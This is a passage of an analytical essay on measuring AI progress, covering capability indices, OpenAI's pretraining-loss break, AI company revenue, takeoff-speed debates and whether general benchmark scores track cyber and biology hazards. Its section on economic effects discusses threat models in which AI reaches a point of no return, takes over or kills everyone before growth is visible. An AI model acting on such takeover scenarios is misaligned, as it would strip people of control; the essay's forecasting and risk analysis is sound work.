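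A model needs results on at least four benchmarks to get a score, which may change slightly as results for other models are added. The index also inherits the weaknesses of its benchmarks. Developers can train for particular tests, and Epoch AI sees some evidence that the makers of open-weight models do this more aggressively. METR has its own combined index, the METR Capability Index (MCI).

### The jump with reasoning models

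In late 2024 OpenAI began to release reasoning models, which developers train with large amounts of reinforcement learning and which write out a long chain of working before they answer. In April 2026 Epoch AI tested whether AI progress had sped up around then. It used four measures: ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, the mathematics index, and an index based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning problems. It fitted eight curves to each, with *t* as time in years:

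| Curve | Formula | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | a + bt | A constant pace |
| Two separate lines | One for reasoning models, one for the rest | A possible jump and change of pace |
| Line with at most one break | The data decide whether to add a break, and where | A possible new pace from some date |
| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c ln t) | Slow acceleration |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | A pace that rises by a fixed amount a year |
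| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)ᵖ, with p above 1 | Acceleration at a rate set by p |
| Exponential | a + beᶜᵗ | A pace that rises by a fixed percentage a year |
| Hyperbola | a + b ÷ (t₀ − t) | Infinite ability by a set date |

A flexible curve can fit old data closely and still predict badly, so Epoch AI tested the curves on data left out of the fit. It fitted each curve to the early results, measured the error of the curve's predictions, added one more result and repeated the process. The main score was the typical error over the following six months.

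Fitting separate lines to reasoning models and other models did best overall on ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. But several smoothly accelerating curves did nearly as well on individual measures, so the evidence that progress sped up is stronger than the evidence for a jump. A real forecaster in the summer of 2024 also could not have fitted the second line, because they had no reasoning models to fit it to.

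A single straight line fitted WeirdML best, with no jump or faster trend. Models get five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers had not aimed their reinforcement learning at conditions like these. It also cautions that WeirdML has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which makes a break hard to detect. The other three measures concentrate on programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check, so their agreement doesn't show that the speed-up was general.

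OpenAI's o3 came out 11 months after GPT-4o and scores 22 points higher on ECI. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024) describes ECI's recent pace, about 14 points a year, as roughly twice the earlier one, which would make the earlier pace about 7 points a year. At that pace, the 22-point gain would have taken a little over three years, so by this rough calculation o3 was about two years ahead of the old trend. That lead reflects both the jump and the faster trend, and OpenAI released o1 between GPT-4o and o3.

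Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher at Redwood Research, reached a compatible conclusion in August 2025. He judged that progress that year had probably been somewhat faster than the historical rate, at least in software engineering, but without very large jumps, even though developers were using much more reinforcement learning. If there was a jump, it came with the first reasoning models, and a faster but fairly steady trend followed.

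The 2024 break in ECI also came mainly from OpenAI's models. nostalgebraist points out that Anthropic's models show no acceleration in 2024, but their scores began to rise about twice as fast in late 2025. OpenAI's models led the field after the first break, so they set the trend in the industry's best scores. A chart of the best score at each date can therefore hide a break at any company that is behind.

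It can be hard to tell a jump from a change of pace, even with a company's own measurements. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, relays METR's finding that Anthropic's internal version of ECI rose about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as in the year before. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew the chart and found that the points also fit quite well with a jump at Anthropic's Mythos models, followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier pace.

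### OpenAI's loss curve

In November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 models since GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fitted two connected straight lines to these losses. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

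These numbers are easier to grasp as perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between. If the loss uses natural logarithms, perplexity fell by about 2 per cent a year under the old trend and 14 per cent under the new one. The loss falls as much in nine months at the new rate as it did in more than five years at the old one.

The ratio of seven is so high partly because the old rate was close to zero. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), Mowshowitz observes that loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were almost three years apart, and started improving again with GPT-5.3. If the old rate had been 0.044, which would still be slow, the ratio would be about 3.5. METR's estimates range from four to ten depending on how one fits the trend, according to a Swedish news report, Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring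 till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

Part of the pattern could come from the measurement. Mowshowitz reports a concern that the figures may not allow for OpenAI's change, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, of tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 150, but one divides it into 250 tokens and the other into 200. Their losses per token are 0.60 and 0.75, so the model with longer tokens looks worse. An uncorrected change of tokenizer could have hidden some of the progress before 2026 and made the later fall look more sudden. OpenAI also says its sample of code is small. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts it.

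Another criticism is that recent models train more heavily on code, which would improve their loss on code in particular. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov measured loss for the base models of 19 open-weight reasoning models on recent web pages, code and miscellaneous text. Losses on the three correlated strongly, which makes the criticism less worrying, although OpenAI's models could differ from the open ones.

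Anthropic published its loss curve on 4 December, with Kaplan's reply to OpenAI. Techkoll reports that METR found Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's. This may be partly because Anthropic's loss was already falling in earlier years, when OpenAI's was nearly flat. The two companies used different data, so the curves don't show which has the lower loss.

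### Why the indices did not bend

OpenAI's models apparently began, suddenly, to improve seven times as fast at their pretraining task, but neither ECI nor METR's MCI shows a matching break. In a 5 December research note summarised by Techkoll, Kinniment, Shetty and Brian Goodrich of METR suggest that models also differ in how well they use extra output, such as longer reasoning, and that getting better at this can raise benchmark scores while the base model's loss hardly changes. Both indices let models use output flexibly, so they measure progress in pretraining and progress in using output together.

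Suppose an index rises by 14 points a year, and in 2025 12 of those points come from better use of output and 2 from better pretraining. If the proportions reverse in 2026, the index rises at the same pace while the loss curve bends sharply. OpenAI's history fits this pattern fairly well. Lorica attributes much of o3's gain over GPT-4o, which has a similar loss, to reinforcement learning. Techkoll reports that Kaplan likewise says large-scale reinforcement learning brought big gains on ECI with almost no change in loss.

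The explanation is still a hypothesis, and METR describes its notes as less thoroughly reviewed than its reports. A fairly simple test is to make the models answer with little or no visible working. If the explanation is right, their scores on this test should have risen slowly from 2023 to 2025 and then much faster from early 2026. The explanation also doesn't account for why the balance would shift from one kind of progress to the other without changing the total pace, which is a bit of a coincidence.

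Ivanov used open-weight models to estimate how much progress loss fails to capture. He predicted each model's ECI score from its release date and its base model's loss, and the fit was close (R² = 0.90). Among models with the same loss, ECI rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year overall, so 52 per cent of that pace was not explained by loss (confidence interval 35 to 75 per cent). Ivanov thinks the result matters for proposals to limit loss, but doubts whether it applies to the leading closed models.

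The loss curve may have bent because the results of several years' work arrived late. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years and then solved the problem. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model from around March 2026, code-named Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition together. On this view, OpenAI applied the accumulated ideas all at once and then trained larger models with computing power it already had. gw doesn't present this as certain, but considers it the default hypothesis.

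If gw is right, the average rate is a better guide than either fitted line, and the curve should flatten again when the backlog runs out. From GPT-4 in March 2023 to November 2026, the two lines imply a fall of about 0.18, or 0.05 a year, which is a little over twice the slow rate and less than a third of the fast one. Anthropic's less pronounced break also fits this explanation, since a company whose pretraining kept improving would have had less to catch up on. Neither observation rules out that AI has started to speed up the research.

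gw's account and METR's note are compatible. A backlog would explain a sudden fall in loss, and better use of output would explain why test scores had risen so quickly while loss was flat. Nine months is also a short time in which to find a break in an index. If better pretraining had raised ECI's pace from 14 points a year to 21, the leading score would be only about 5 points higher by now than the old trend implied, and one unusually good or bad release could produce a gap of that size.

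### Scales without a natural unit

A more basic objection to all of these trends is that ability has no natural unit. Length has one because two one-metre rods laid end to end make two metres. Abilities can't be added this way, so a claim that a model improved as much this year as last depends on how someone chose to space the scale.

In item response theory, the scale used to measure ability is a choice. Replacing each model's ability *θ* with *φ* = *e* to the power *θ*, and writing ln *φ* wherever the formula had *θ*, gives a new formula that predicts exactly the same scores. No test result could show which version is right, but linear growth in *θ* is exponential growth in *φ*. Epoch AI's claim that ECI is linear holds only given the form of the curve it fits, and Epoch AI says that other things people care about need not be linear in ECI.

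The choice of scale can create or remove a jump. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about 5 hours, and Opus 4.6, two and a half months later, had about 12. The longest horizon had taken almost seven years to grow from 2 seconds to 5 hours. At that average rate in hours, another 7 hours would have taken more than nine years, so AI Impacts' formula would put Opus 4.6 about nine years ahead of a linear trend, just short of a moderate jump. Measured in doublings, the gain is only 1.3, which is one to three months ahead of trend at METR's rates since 2023 and 2024.

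The logarithmic scale is the better choice here because it predicted later horizons far more accurately than the linear one would have. But that accuracy doesn't establish that going from 5 hours to 10 is as much progress as going from 5 minutes to 10, and Fithian's flat stretch suggests that for AI systems it isn't.

Agreement between ECI and the time horizon is weaker evidence than it would be if the two measures were independent. Both rely heavily on programming and mathematics, and researchers keep replacing the tests in both with ones that suit the models of the time. These similarities could partly explain the acceleration of 2024, in which case the two measures share some errors.

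The order of the models and the dates on which they first passed particular tests don't depend on the spacing. If an open-weight model reaches a score in July that a closed model reached in January, it is six months behind however the scale is spaced. An official who wants to know whether AI can break into a certain kind of network can look at that result directly, without a scale.

Sudden breaks also remain after rescaling, provided the new scale is a smooth function of the old one. If the pace triples overnight, it still triples on the new scale, because the pace just before the break and the pace just after it occur at the same level of ability and are therefore multiplied by the same number. A true jump also remains a jump, though its size may change. Rescaling can remove gradual acceleration, however, because a suitable scale can straighten any smooth rising curve. In practice, the data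 are sparse enough that a sudden break and a gradual one can look alike, which was Epoch AI's difficulty with the reasoning models.

ECI shows no break in February 2026 to match the sevenfold break in OpenAI's pretraining loss, and a change that large would be hard to miss even in nine months of noisy data. If ECI were simply pretraining loss on another smooth scale, it would show the same break, however Epoch AI had spaced the points. So unless the break in loss is a measurement error, ECI must depend on something that loss doesn't measure.

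## Economic value: revenue, output and growth

A model can score well on a test without doing anything that people would pay for. Measures of economic value address this by counting money, customers or finished products. They range from tests based on paid work, which researchers can run as soon as a model exists, to GDP, which covers almost everything people buy but may take years to show an effect.

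| Measure | What it counts | What it misses | Rough response time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests of paid work | Jobs done to a professional standard | Vague, interactive or physical work | Days or weeks |
| Users and customers | People or firms using a product | How much each one benefits | Days or weeks |
| Revenue | Payments to the AI company | Costs; customers' gains beyond the price | Weeks to a quarter |
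| Firm output | Finished products, such as software releases | Quality; tools made for internal use | Months |
| Employment | People in work | Changes in what they do all day | Months to years |
| GDP | Market value of final goods and services | Most free use | Years |

### Tests based on paid work

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) is an OpenAI benchmark of tasks from 44 occupations that together earn about $3 trillion a year. The researchers took the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5 per cent of US GDP and chose the mainly digital occupations with the largest wage bills in each. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience supplied 1,320 tasks based on their own work, which take an expert seven hours on average. A task's price is the time it takes multiplied by the occupation's median hourly wage.

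Other professionals then compared the models' work with an expert's, without being told which was which. Claude Opus 4.1, the best of the seven models tested, matched or beat the expert on 47.6 per cent of the 220 tasks in the main comparison. Grading is slow and subjective. Each comparison took over an hour, with nine comparisons per task for each model, and human graders agreed only 71 per cent of the time.

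GDPval's main score is a performance measure because it counts tasks won, not dollars. Converting it into money requires accounting for the time people spend checking the model's work. For example, say a task takes an expert seven hours, trying the model and checking its work takes one hour, and the expert does the task alone if the model fails. If the model succeeds half the time, the expert spends 1 + 0.5 × 7 = 4.5 hours on average. If it succeeds one time in ten, the average is 7.3 hours, which is longer than working without the model. Improvements in the model are therefore worth nothing to this expert until it succeeds more than one time in seven.

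*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) values projects at what people charged for them. Its 240 projects come mostly from freelancers, who supplied the brief, the input files, the finished work and its cost. The average project took 28.9 hours and cost $633. Evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as the commissioned work. In October 2025, the best AI agent passed on 2.5 per cent of projects.

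The researchers also report the total value of the projects an agent completes, out of a possible $143,991. An agent's share of this value can differ greatly from its share of projects completed, because a few projects are very expensive. The median price is $200, so the cheaper half of the projects are worth at most $24,000 altogether. An agent that completed only those would have automated half the projects but earned at most about a sixth of the money.

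Their measure closest to net value is "autoflation", the percentage fall in the total cost of a set of projects if a buyer uses the cheapest method that works for each one. Suppose freelancers charge $900 and $100 for two projects, and an AI can do the second for $10. The total falls from $1,000 to $910, so autoflation is 9 per cent. An AI that completed a project but cost more than the freelancer would add nothing to autoflation.

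GDPval and the Remote Labor Index gave very different impressions of AI in the same year. GDPval's instructions include everything the model needs, and models did worse when the researchers gave them less context. The Remote Labor Index's projects are about four times as long as GDPval's tasks and include much more design, architecture and video work, but the index leaves out projects that require talking to the client. Both sets of results are more than a year old, so they are weak evidence of what today's models can do.

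### What revenue leaves out

Counts of users and customers respond quickly, but they can rise without any improvement in the model, such as when a company adds an AI assistant to a product that millions of people already use. Counts of large customers also depend on the spending threshold. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, reports that Anthropic had 11,900 business customers worth more than $100,000 a year, up from 950 in September 2025. A firm whose annual spending rose from $90,000 to $110,000 would count as a new large customer, even though it already used the model.

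Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose from $1.4 billion to $17 billion in the year to September 2026 (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Customers clearly find the product useful, but revenue isn't net value, most obviously because it leaves out costs. In 2025 Anthropic took in nearly $4.6 billion and made an operating loss of $8.06 billion (Dina 2026, *'We must pay Google the difference'*).

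Revenue and profit can also move in opposite directions. Between the second and third quarters of 2026, Anthropic's revenue grew by 47 per cent, while an operating profit of $974 million became an operating loss of $567 million. Nolan reports that the company mainly blamed the high price of computing power bought at short notice. Whether Anthropic made a profit also depends on which costs are counted. In the third quarter, it made a profit of 15 per cent of revenue if stock-based pay and charitable charges are excluded, but lost $23.3 billion if an accounting charge on its convertible notes is included.

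Revenue also leaves out what customers gain beyond the price they pay. If a firm pays an AI company $50 for work that would otherwise have cost $500, the AI company records the $50 but not the firm's $450 saving. Revenue doesn't subtract third parties' losses either, so the company would record the same $50 from a customer who used the model to break into a hospital's network.

Prices affect revenue too. Anthropic's price cuts and discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. With the same usage but no cuts or discounts, revenue would have grown by about 52 per cent. Customers saved that $600 million, so revenue growth understated the growth in value that quarter.

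A few contracts can greatly affect an AI company's revenue. Two customers supplied nearly a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, and Dina notes that many of its largest customers had no long-term contract. By the third quarter of 2026, customers outside the top five supplied 79 per cent of revenue, according to Sacra, a firm that researches private companies. If one big customer left for a rival, the lost revenue could still look like a setback for AI, even though the customer had only changed supplier.

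Revenue is also hard to compare between companies because they count it differently. When customers buy through a cloud platform, Anthropic records everything they pay, while OpenAI records only its own share (You and Bye, 2026, *An update on AI's most important number*). If a customer pays $100 and the platform keeps $20, Anthropic would record $100 in revenue and OpenAI would record $80 for the same sale.

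### Does revenue jump?

Anthropic's plan to sell shares to the public has produced enough quarterly figures to test whether its revenue jumped. *Anthropic, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports revenue of $197 million for the last quarter of 2024. *Anthropic revenue surges to over $11.5 billion in second quarter* (Lipschultz and Metz, 2026) gives the figure for the second quarter of 2025, and the other quarters can be calculated from totals in Tully and Sacra.

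Over the four quarters to the end of 2025, revenue grew by an average of 79 per cent a quarter, or 0.584 on a natural logarithmic scale. In the next quarter it went from $2.04 billion to $4.73 billion. The formula for an exponential trend gives:

*months ahead of trend = 3 × (ln(4.73 ÷ 2.04) ÷ 0.584 − 1) ≈ 1.3*

| Quarter | Revenue, $ billion | Growth on previous quarter | Months ahead of 2025 trend |
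|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2024 | 0.20 | | |
| Q1 2025 | 0.37 | 89% | |
| Q2 2025 | 0.79 | 111% | |
| Q3 2025 | 1.39 | 76% | |
| Q4 2025 | 2.04 | 47% | |
| Q1 2026 | 4.73 | 132% | 1.3 |
| Q2 2026 | 11.56 | 144% | 1.6 |
| Q3 2026 | 16.96 | 47% | −1.0 |

Anthropic's fastest growth was never two months ahead of trend in a single quarter. If the trend is based only on the slow last quarter of 2025, the first quarter of 2026 was 3.5 months ahead. A linear trend would put the second quarter of 2026 about three and a half years ahead, but few people would expect a young company to add the same number of dollars every quarter.

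Jumps are hard to detect here, partly because the trend is so steep that revenue would have had to grow almost 19-fold in one quarter to be a year ahead of it. Quarterly totals also smooth out sudden changes. If a company's daily sales tripled overnight, halfway through an otherwise flat quarter, its revenue for the quarter would only double.

Combined revenue gives better evidence of a trend break. You and Bye add together OpenAI's and Anthropic's annualised revenue, which removes the effect of customers moving between the two. The total grew 3.1-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, then from $30 billion to $105 billion by August 2026, a rate of 7.5-fold a year. That put it about four months ahead of the trend of the previous two years. They suggest that coding agents may have become good enough around the release of Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025. Anthropic's scores on the Epoch Capabilities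 Index also began to rise faster at roughly that time.

Revenue came closest to a jump with ChatGPT. OpenAI reportedly earned $28 million in 2022 and reached $1 billion in annualised revenue in 2023. GPT-3 had already been on sale as a niche product, so a more convenient way to use a language model accounted for much of the increase, although GPT-4 also arrived that year. Growth then slowed to about threefold in 2024. Epoch AI ran a statistical test for a lasting change in the growth rate of OpenAI's revenue and found one at the end of 2023.

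Past revenue growth has also predicted later revenue fairly well. Epoch AI extrapolated growth of 3.4-fold a year for OpenAI and tenfold for Anthropic. These rates implied that Anthropic would catch up in August 2026, when each company would have about $43 billion in annualised revenue. OpenAI had just over $40 billion that month. Anthropic had reportedly reached $65 billion by the end of July, which put it only about two months ahead of the forecast at tenfold growth a year.

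The slowdown in the third quarter may not last. Growth also slowed to 47 per cent in the last quarter of 2025, then nearly tripled in the next quarter.

### From code to finished software

Revenue shows that firms are buying AI but not how much more they produce with it. The best evidence on output comes from programming. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It drew on records of their AI use to compare those who adopted AI tools with similar developers who hadn't.

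Autocomplete tools raised the number of commits (saved changes to code) by 40 per cent. The cumulative increase was 140 per cent with interactive coding agents and 180 per cent with autonomous agents. But Demirer and colleagues found that the number of projects rose by only 50 per cent and releases by 30 per cent. Quartz (2026) reports a wider gap from the same study, with 741 per cent more lines of code and 20 per cent more releases. These figures may refer only to the latest tools.

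The researchers' explanation is that human work, such as reviewing code, holds up the rest. They estimate an elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort of 0.25, which is low and means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. A standard formula from economics shows how strong this effect is. Let *A* be the amount of coding and *H* the amount of human work on everything else, with both starting at 1 and given equal weight for simplicity:

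*output = (½ × A⁻³ + ½ × H⁻³) to the power −⅓*

The exponent −3 is 1 − 1 ÷ 0.25, where 0.25 is the elasticity. If coding rises by 180 per cent, *A* is 2.8 and output rises by 24 per cent, close to the 30 per cent that the researchers found. Even infinite coding would raise output by only 26 per cent. But if *A* stayed at 2.8 and AI doubled the amount of reviewing and other human work that got done, output would be 127 per cent above where it started. A firm's output can therefore rise only a little during years of better coding, then rise quickly once the other steps improve.

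Demirer and colleagues found a moderate increase in new apps across four large app marketplaces, but no increase in total usage. People have limited time for apps, so better ones may mostly replace others. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) finds that public software creation has sped up in the era of coding agents, and counts more than 1.1 million public instruction files named AGENTS.md on GitHub. It cautions that these measures don't establish how much more usable software there is, or that agents caused the increase. The measures also exclude tools that firms build for their own staff and never publish.

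Coding activity may be a better guide to danger than software releases. A criminal who writes malicious software needs no approval from a legal department or an app store, and can release it with faults that a legitimate company would spend weeks fixing. Attackers also face bottlenecks, such as choosing targets and collecting the money, but there is no reason to expect these to reduce a 180 per cent gain to 30 per cent.

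### Employment and GDP

Employment figures are even harder to interpret. An employer can use AI to do the same work with fewer people or more work with the same people, and only the first reduces the number of jobs. That number also stays the same if a translator switches from translating to correcting a model's drafts. Firms that need fewer staff may hire less for a few years, which is hard to distinguish from the effect of high interest rates or a weak economy.

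GDP adds up the market value of final goods and services. It covers far more of the economy than any AI company's accounts, but it is an awkward measure of AI's value. Free use of AI mostly doesn't count, and a firm's AI subscription is a cost of making whatever the firm sells, so it adds to GDP only through those sales. A new data centre counts as investment at once, so AI can raise GDP before anyone has made good use of it.

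AI's effect on GDP is also hard to see while the industry is small. You and Bye put the whole generative AI market at nearly $200 billion a year, around one-thousandth of the world economy. If each dollar of revenue added a dollar to world output, and revenue tripled every year, the first year would add 0.2 per cent of today's output, the second 0.6 per cent and the third 1.8 per cent. World output normally grows by around 3 per cent a year, so the effect would not be obvious until the third year. On this trend, the industry would be as large as today's world economy in about six years. You and Bye call this extrapolation very naive, but it shows how late even extremely fast growth would become visible in GDP.

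Real delays could be longer. Patwardhan and colleagues point out that electricity and computers took years or decades to spread through the economy because firms and regulators had to change how they worked. They therefore regard GDP and adoption rates as lagging indicators, and built GDPval partly to get an earlier signal.

### Would large economic effects come first?

A late signal could still be useful if catastrophe came later. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, expects large economic effects to arrive before AI becomes powerful enough to decide humanity's future. He describes a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over a four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. That four-year doubling requires growth of about 19 per cent a year, some six times the usual rate, so a slow takeoff would give the world several years of warning.

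Christiano argues that a slightly less capable system usually exists before a decisive one, and that people will put it to profitable use. If AI that could transform the world is nearly possible, AI that could do a large share of office work is probably possible already, and firms have an enormous incentive to build and sell it. A decisive system could arrive without warning only if all these firms missed the profits from weaker ones. The history of technology gives his argument some support, because people who care about a measure usually find many small ways to improve results on it. In a 2021 debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers to warn of catastrophe from AI, Christiano treated nuclear weapons as the outer limit of what seemed plausible.

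Daniel Kokotajlo's *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020) replies that the important date is the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk. AI would cause both faster growth and the point of no return, but perhaps through different abilities and after different delays. Anyone who expects them to arrive together, or faster growth to come first, has to show that the abilities and the delays are closely related.

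Kokotajlo gives several reasons why growth might come second. Automating millions of jobs requires AI that is cheaper than the workers, whereas a political faction could afford a single brilliant system that cost a million dollars a day. Transforming an economy also takes time, because it means designing products and building factories, while Cortés conquered Mexico in only two years. Governments in a cold war might hoard their best AI and never sell it. Finally, destruction may be easier than growth. Kokotajlo writes that dozens of actors could already cause an existential catastrophe, but none could speed up the world economy.

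Kokotajlo's main historical example is European colonialism. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, and he thinks it was already very hard for anyone else to reverse this. World output was still roughly on its ancient trend and didn't accelerate strongly until around 1850. He admits the comparison is loose. It is also weaker evidence against other value measures than against GDP, because someone tracking cargo through European-held ports would presumably have seen the change much sooner.

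Kokotajlo claims only that the point of no return could easily come before GDP accelerates, not that it will. In one of his scenarios, this happens even though weaker AI is already extremely profitable and everyone is alarmed about it. So Kokotajlo and Christiano may agree that profits come early, and disagree mainly about whether those profits would transform the economy before the point of no return.

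Yudkowsky goes further, arguing that the quantity that matters need not rise smoothly just because many others do. In the 2021 debate he said he mainly expected growth to stay at about 5 per cent a year until AI abruptly killed everyone. The best historical support is again the atomic bomb, because the price of explosive energy gave no sign that it was coming.

Regulation strengthens Yudkowsky's case. A government can forbid an AI to practise medicine or approve a building, so AI may be very capable in those industries for years while output hardly changes. *Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of “slow takeoff”* argues for a separate term for a period when powerful AI tools exist without making everyone rich. *Takeoff speeds report* separates growth in AI's capabilities from growth in its impact, and considers the possibility that regulation blocks most of the economic impact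 until an AI is powerful enough to take over.

Yudkowsky's view is hard to test in advance. He expects growth to stay ordinary until the disaster, so years of ordinary growth are no evidence against his view, and someone who expects no disaster would predict the same growth. Christiano's view is easier to falsify, since a catastrophe in a normal economy would refute it.

### What 2025 and 2026 show

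Christiano was right that weaker systems would go into profitable use first. OpenAI and Anthropic's revenue reached a rate of $105 billion a year by August 2026 without a large jump. But world output is nowhere near doubling in four years, and in April 2026 economists could not yet see AI's effect in aggregate statistics. His claim about GDP has therefore not been properly tested.

GPT-6 Astra reached OpenAI's highest level of cyber capability when the whole generative AI market was around a thousandth of the world economy. Although this isn't a point of no return, it shows that the abilities companies consider most dangerous can come before visible economic growth, as Kokotajlo expected. Extrapolating a smooth curve of past revenue could not have predicted Astra's sevenfold gain over its predecessor at exploiting software flaws.

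Revenue also misses models that companies don't sell. Anthropic at first gave its Mythos model only to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. Companies can also use unreleased models for their own research, which no customer pays for. Kokotajlo imagined governments hoarding AI in a cold war, but developers can also withhold it for safety or to keep an advantage. Even a few months' delay matters, because AI systems improve a great deal in that time. Christiano's argument depends on firms selling what they can build, so it weakens as the gap between their best model and their best product grows.

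Revenue is a poor measure of AI systems that people can use for free. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that China's six leading AI firms earn about 10 per cent of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined AI revenue. Yet GLM-5.3, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, has the best cyber abilities of any open-weight model and is only six or seven months behind the best closed models in this area. A government that monitored only the companies with the highest revenue would miss GLM-5.3.

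Much of the disagreement depends on how widely people must use an AI before it can cause a catastrophe. If it would need control of factories, power grids and a large part of the workforce, people would first have to buy and install it in all those places, so revenue and output would rise for years before the catastrophe. If one copy in one data centre is enough, or one person with a cheap subscription who plans to make a pathogen, the effect on revenue and output could be too small to notice. Value measures are therefore more useful for predicting a gradual loss of human control over the economy than for predicting cyberattacks or biological attacks.

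Revenue may be more useful as a sign of what companies will build next. Better AI brings in more money, which pays for more computing power, which helps to produce better AI. Anthropic has committed to spending about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure, according to Nolan. Tully found that Anthropic could not cancel about 70 per cent of its main infrastructure contracts, by value. It must pay for that computing power even if its sales disappoint, so a fall in revenue would not necessarily mean it was about to train smaller models.

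## Do general scores track dangerous capabilities?

Performance scores are available within days of a model's release, long before anyone can see its effect on revenue or output. They could be a useful warning of danger if a model's general ability closely tracked its ability to do harm. Cybersecurity and biology are the fields with the most evidence on whether it does.

### General ability and hazardous knowledge

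*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) used the scores of 26 chat models, now old, on 12 ordinary benchmarks covering subjects from school mathematics to medicine. It combined these scores into the weighted average on which the models differed most. This average, the first principal component, accounted for 71 per cent of the variation in the scores. The paper then compared the average with results on WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions used as a proxy for hazardous knowledge. The table gives rank correlations, where 1 means that two measures put the models in the same order.

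| Hazardous knowledge | Correlation with general ability | Correlation with training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Chemistry | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Cybersecurity | 0.86 | 0.86 |

The paper prints these as negative numbers because it scores a model as safer when it knows less hazardous material. Ranking the models by training compute, which a developer knows in advance, worked about as well as ranking them by general ability.

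These correlations are high, but the models differed widely in ability. The weakest had half a billion parameters, and the strongest were among the best open-weight models of the time. Almost any test would rank models that far apart in the same order. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of ordinary benchmarks, and warns that a wide range of model release dates inflates such figures.

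A regulator more often has to compare models that are close together. A standard formula from psychology gives an idea of what happens then. If *r* is the correlation across all models, and *u* is the spread of general ability in a narrower group as a fraction of the full spread, then:

*correlation in the narrower group = r × u ÷ √(1 − r² + r² × u²)*

If the correlation across all models is 0.88, the standard formula for range restriction gives a correlation of 0.35 within a group whose general scores are one-fifth as spread out. This figure is only illustrative, because the formula assumes a straight-line relationship with even scatter. But a general score can be excellent at separating a frontier model from a tiny one and still be poor at identifying the more hazardous of two frontier models.

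Newer studies use much better models but don't test hazardous knowledge. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) analysed 96 model configurations (each a model at a particular reasoning setting) that had scores on all 12 benchmarks in July 2026. The first principal component accounted for 79.4 per cent of the variation in scores. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor explained 75 per cent of the variation across 10 benchmarks and 156 models. Both studies used scores from Artificial Analysis, so their results are only partly independent.

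Release date predicts about half of the variation in Zhu's common factor. When Zhu removed the effect of release date from every benchmark, the first factor's share of the benchmarks' shared variation fell from 74.5 to 59.6 per cent. The size of that fall is very uncertain, and its 95 per cent interval includes zero. Still, benchmarks probably agree partly just because newer models are better at most things.

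Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two possible reasons for the agreement. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, so improving it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and scores rise together only because developers work on all of them. Epoch AI cites the second principal component in its data as weak evidence for the contingent view. Claude models tended to score high on this component because they were relatively good at agentic tasks and relatively bad at vision and advanced mathematics, which roughly matches what people take Anthropic's priorities to be. As of August 2026, Epoch AI still considered the question open (*9 big questions benchmarks can help answer*, 2026).

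If the correlation between general scores and hazardous abilities is deep, it would persist whatever developers did. If it is contingent, it would last only while developers trained everything together. A company might then barely change its model's general score by removing hazardous biology from the training data or by training heavily on cybersecurity.

Microsoft's safety policy relies on a link between general scores and dangerous capabilities. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* quotes the company as using benchmarks of reasoning, planning and software engineering as leading indicators of high-risk capabilities, with deeper assessments to establish whether a model has them. This approach seems sensible provided that dangerous capabilities don't get far ahead of general scores, as they may have done in cybersecurity in April 2026.

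### The cyber trend before Mythos

The UK government's AI Security Institute has tested models' hacking abilities since 2023. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that models completed apprentice-level cyber tasks half the time, up from just over 10 per cent in early 2024.

AISI also calculates a cyber time horizon, using an 80 per cent success rate. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a cyber horizon of 16 minutes. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the institute estimated in November 2025 that the horizon was doubling every 8 months, which implies 2.8-fold growth in a year. In February 2026 it revised the doubling time to 4.7 months for the period since late 2024, which implies almost sixfold growth in a year. The newer estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model was left out.

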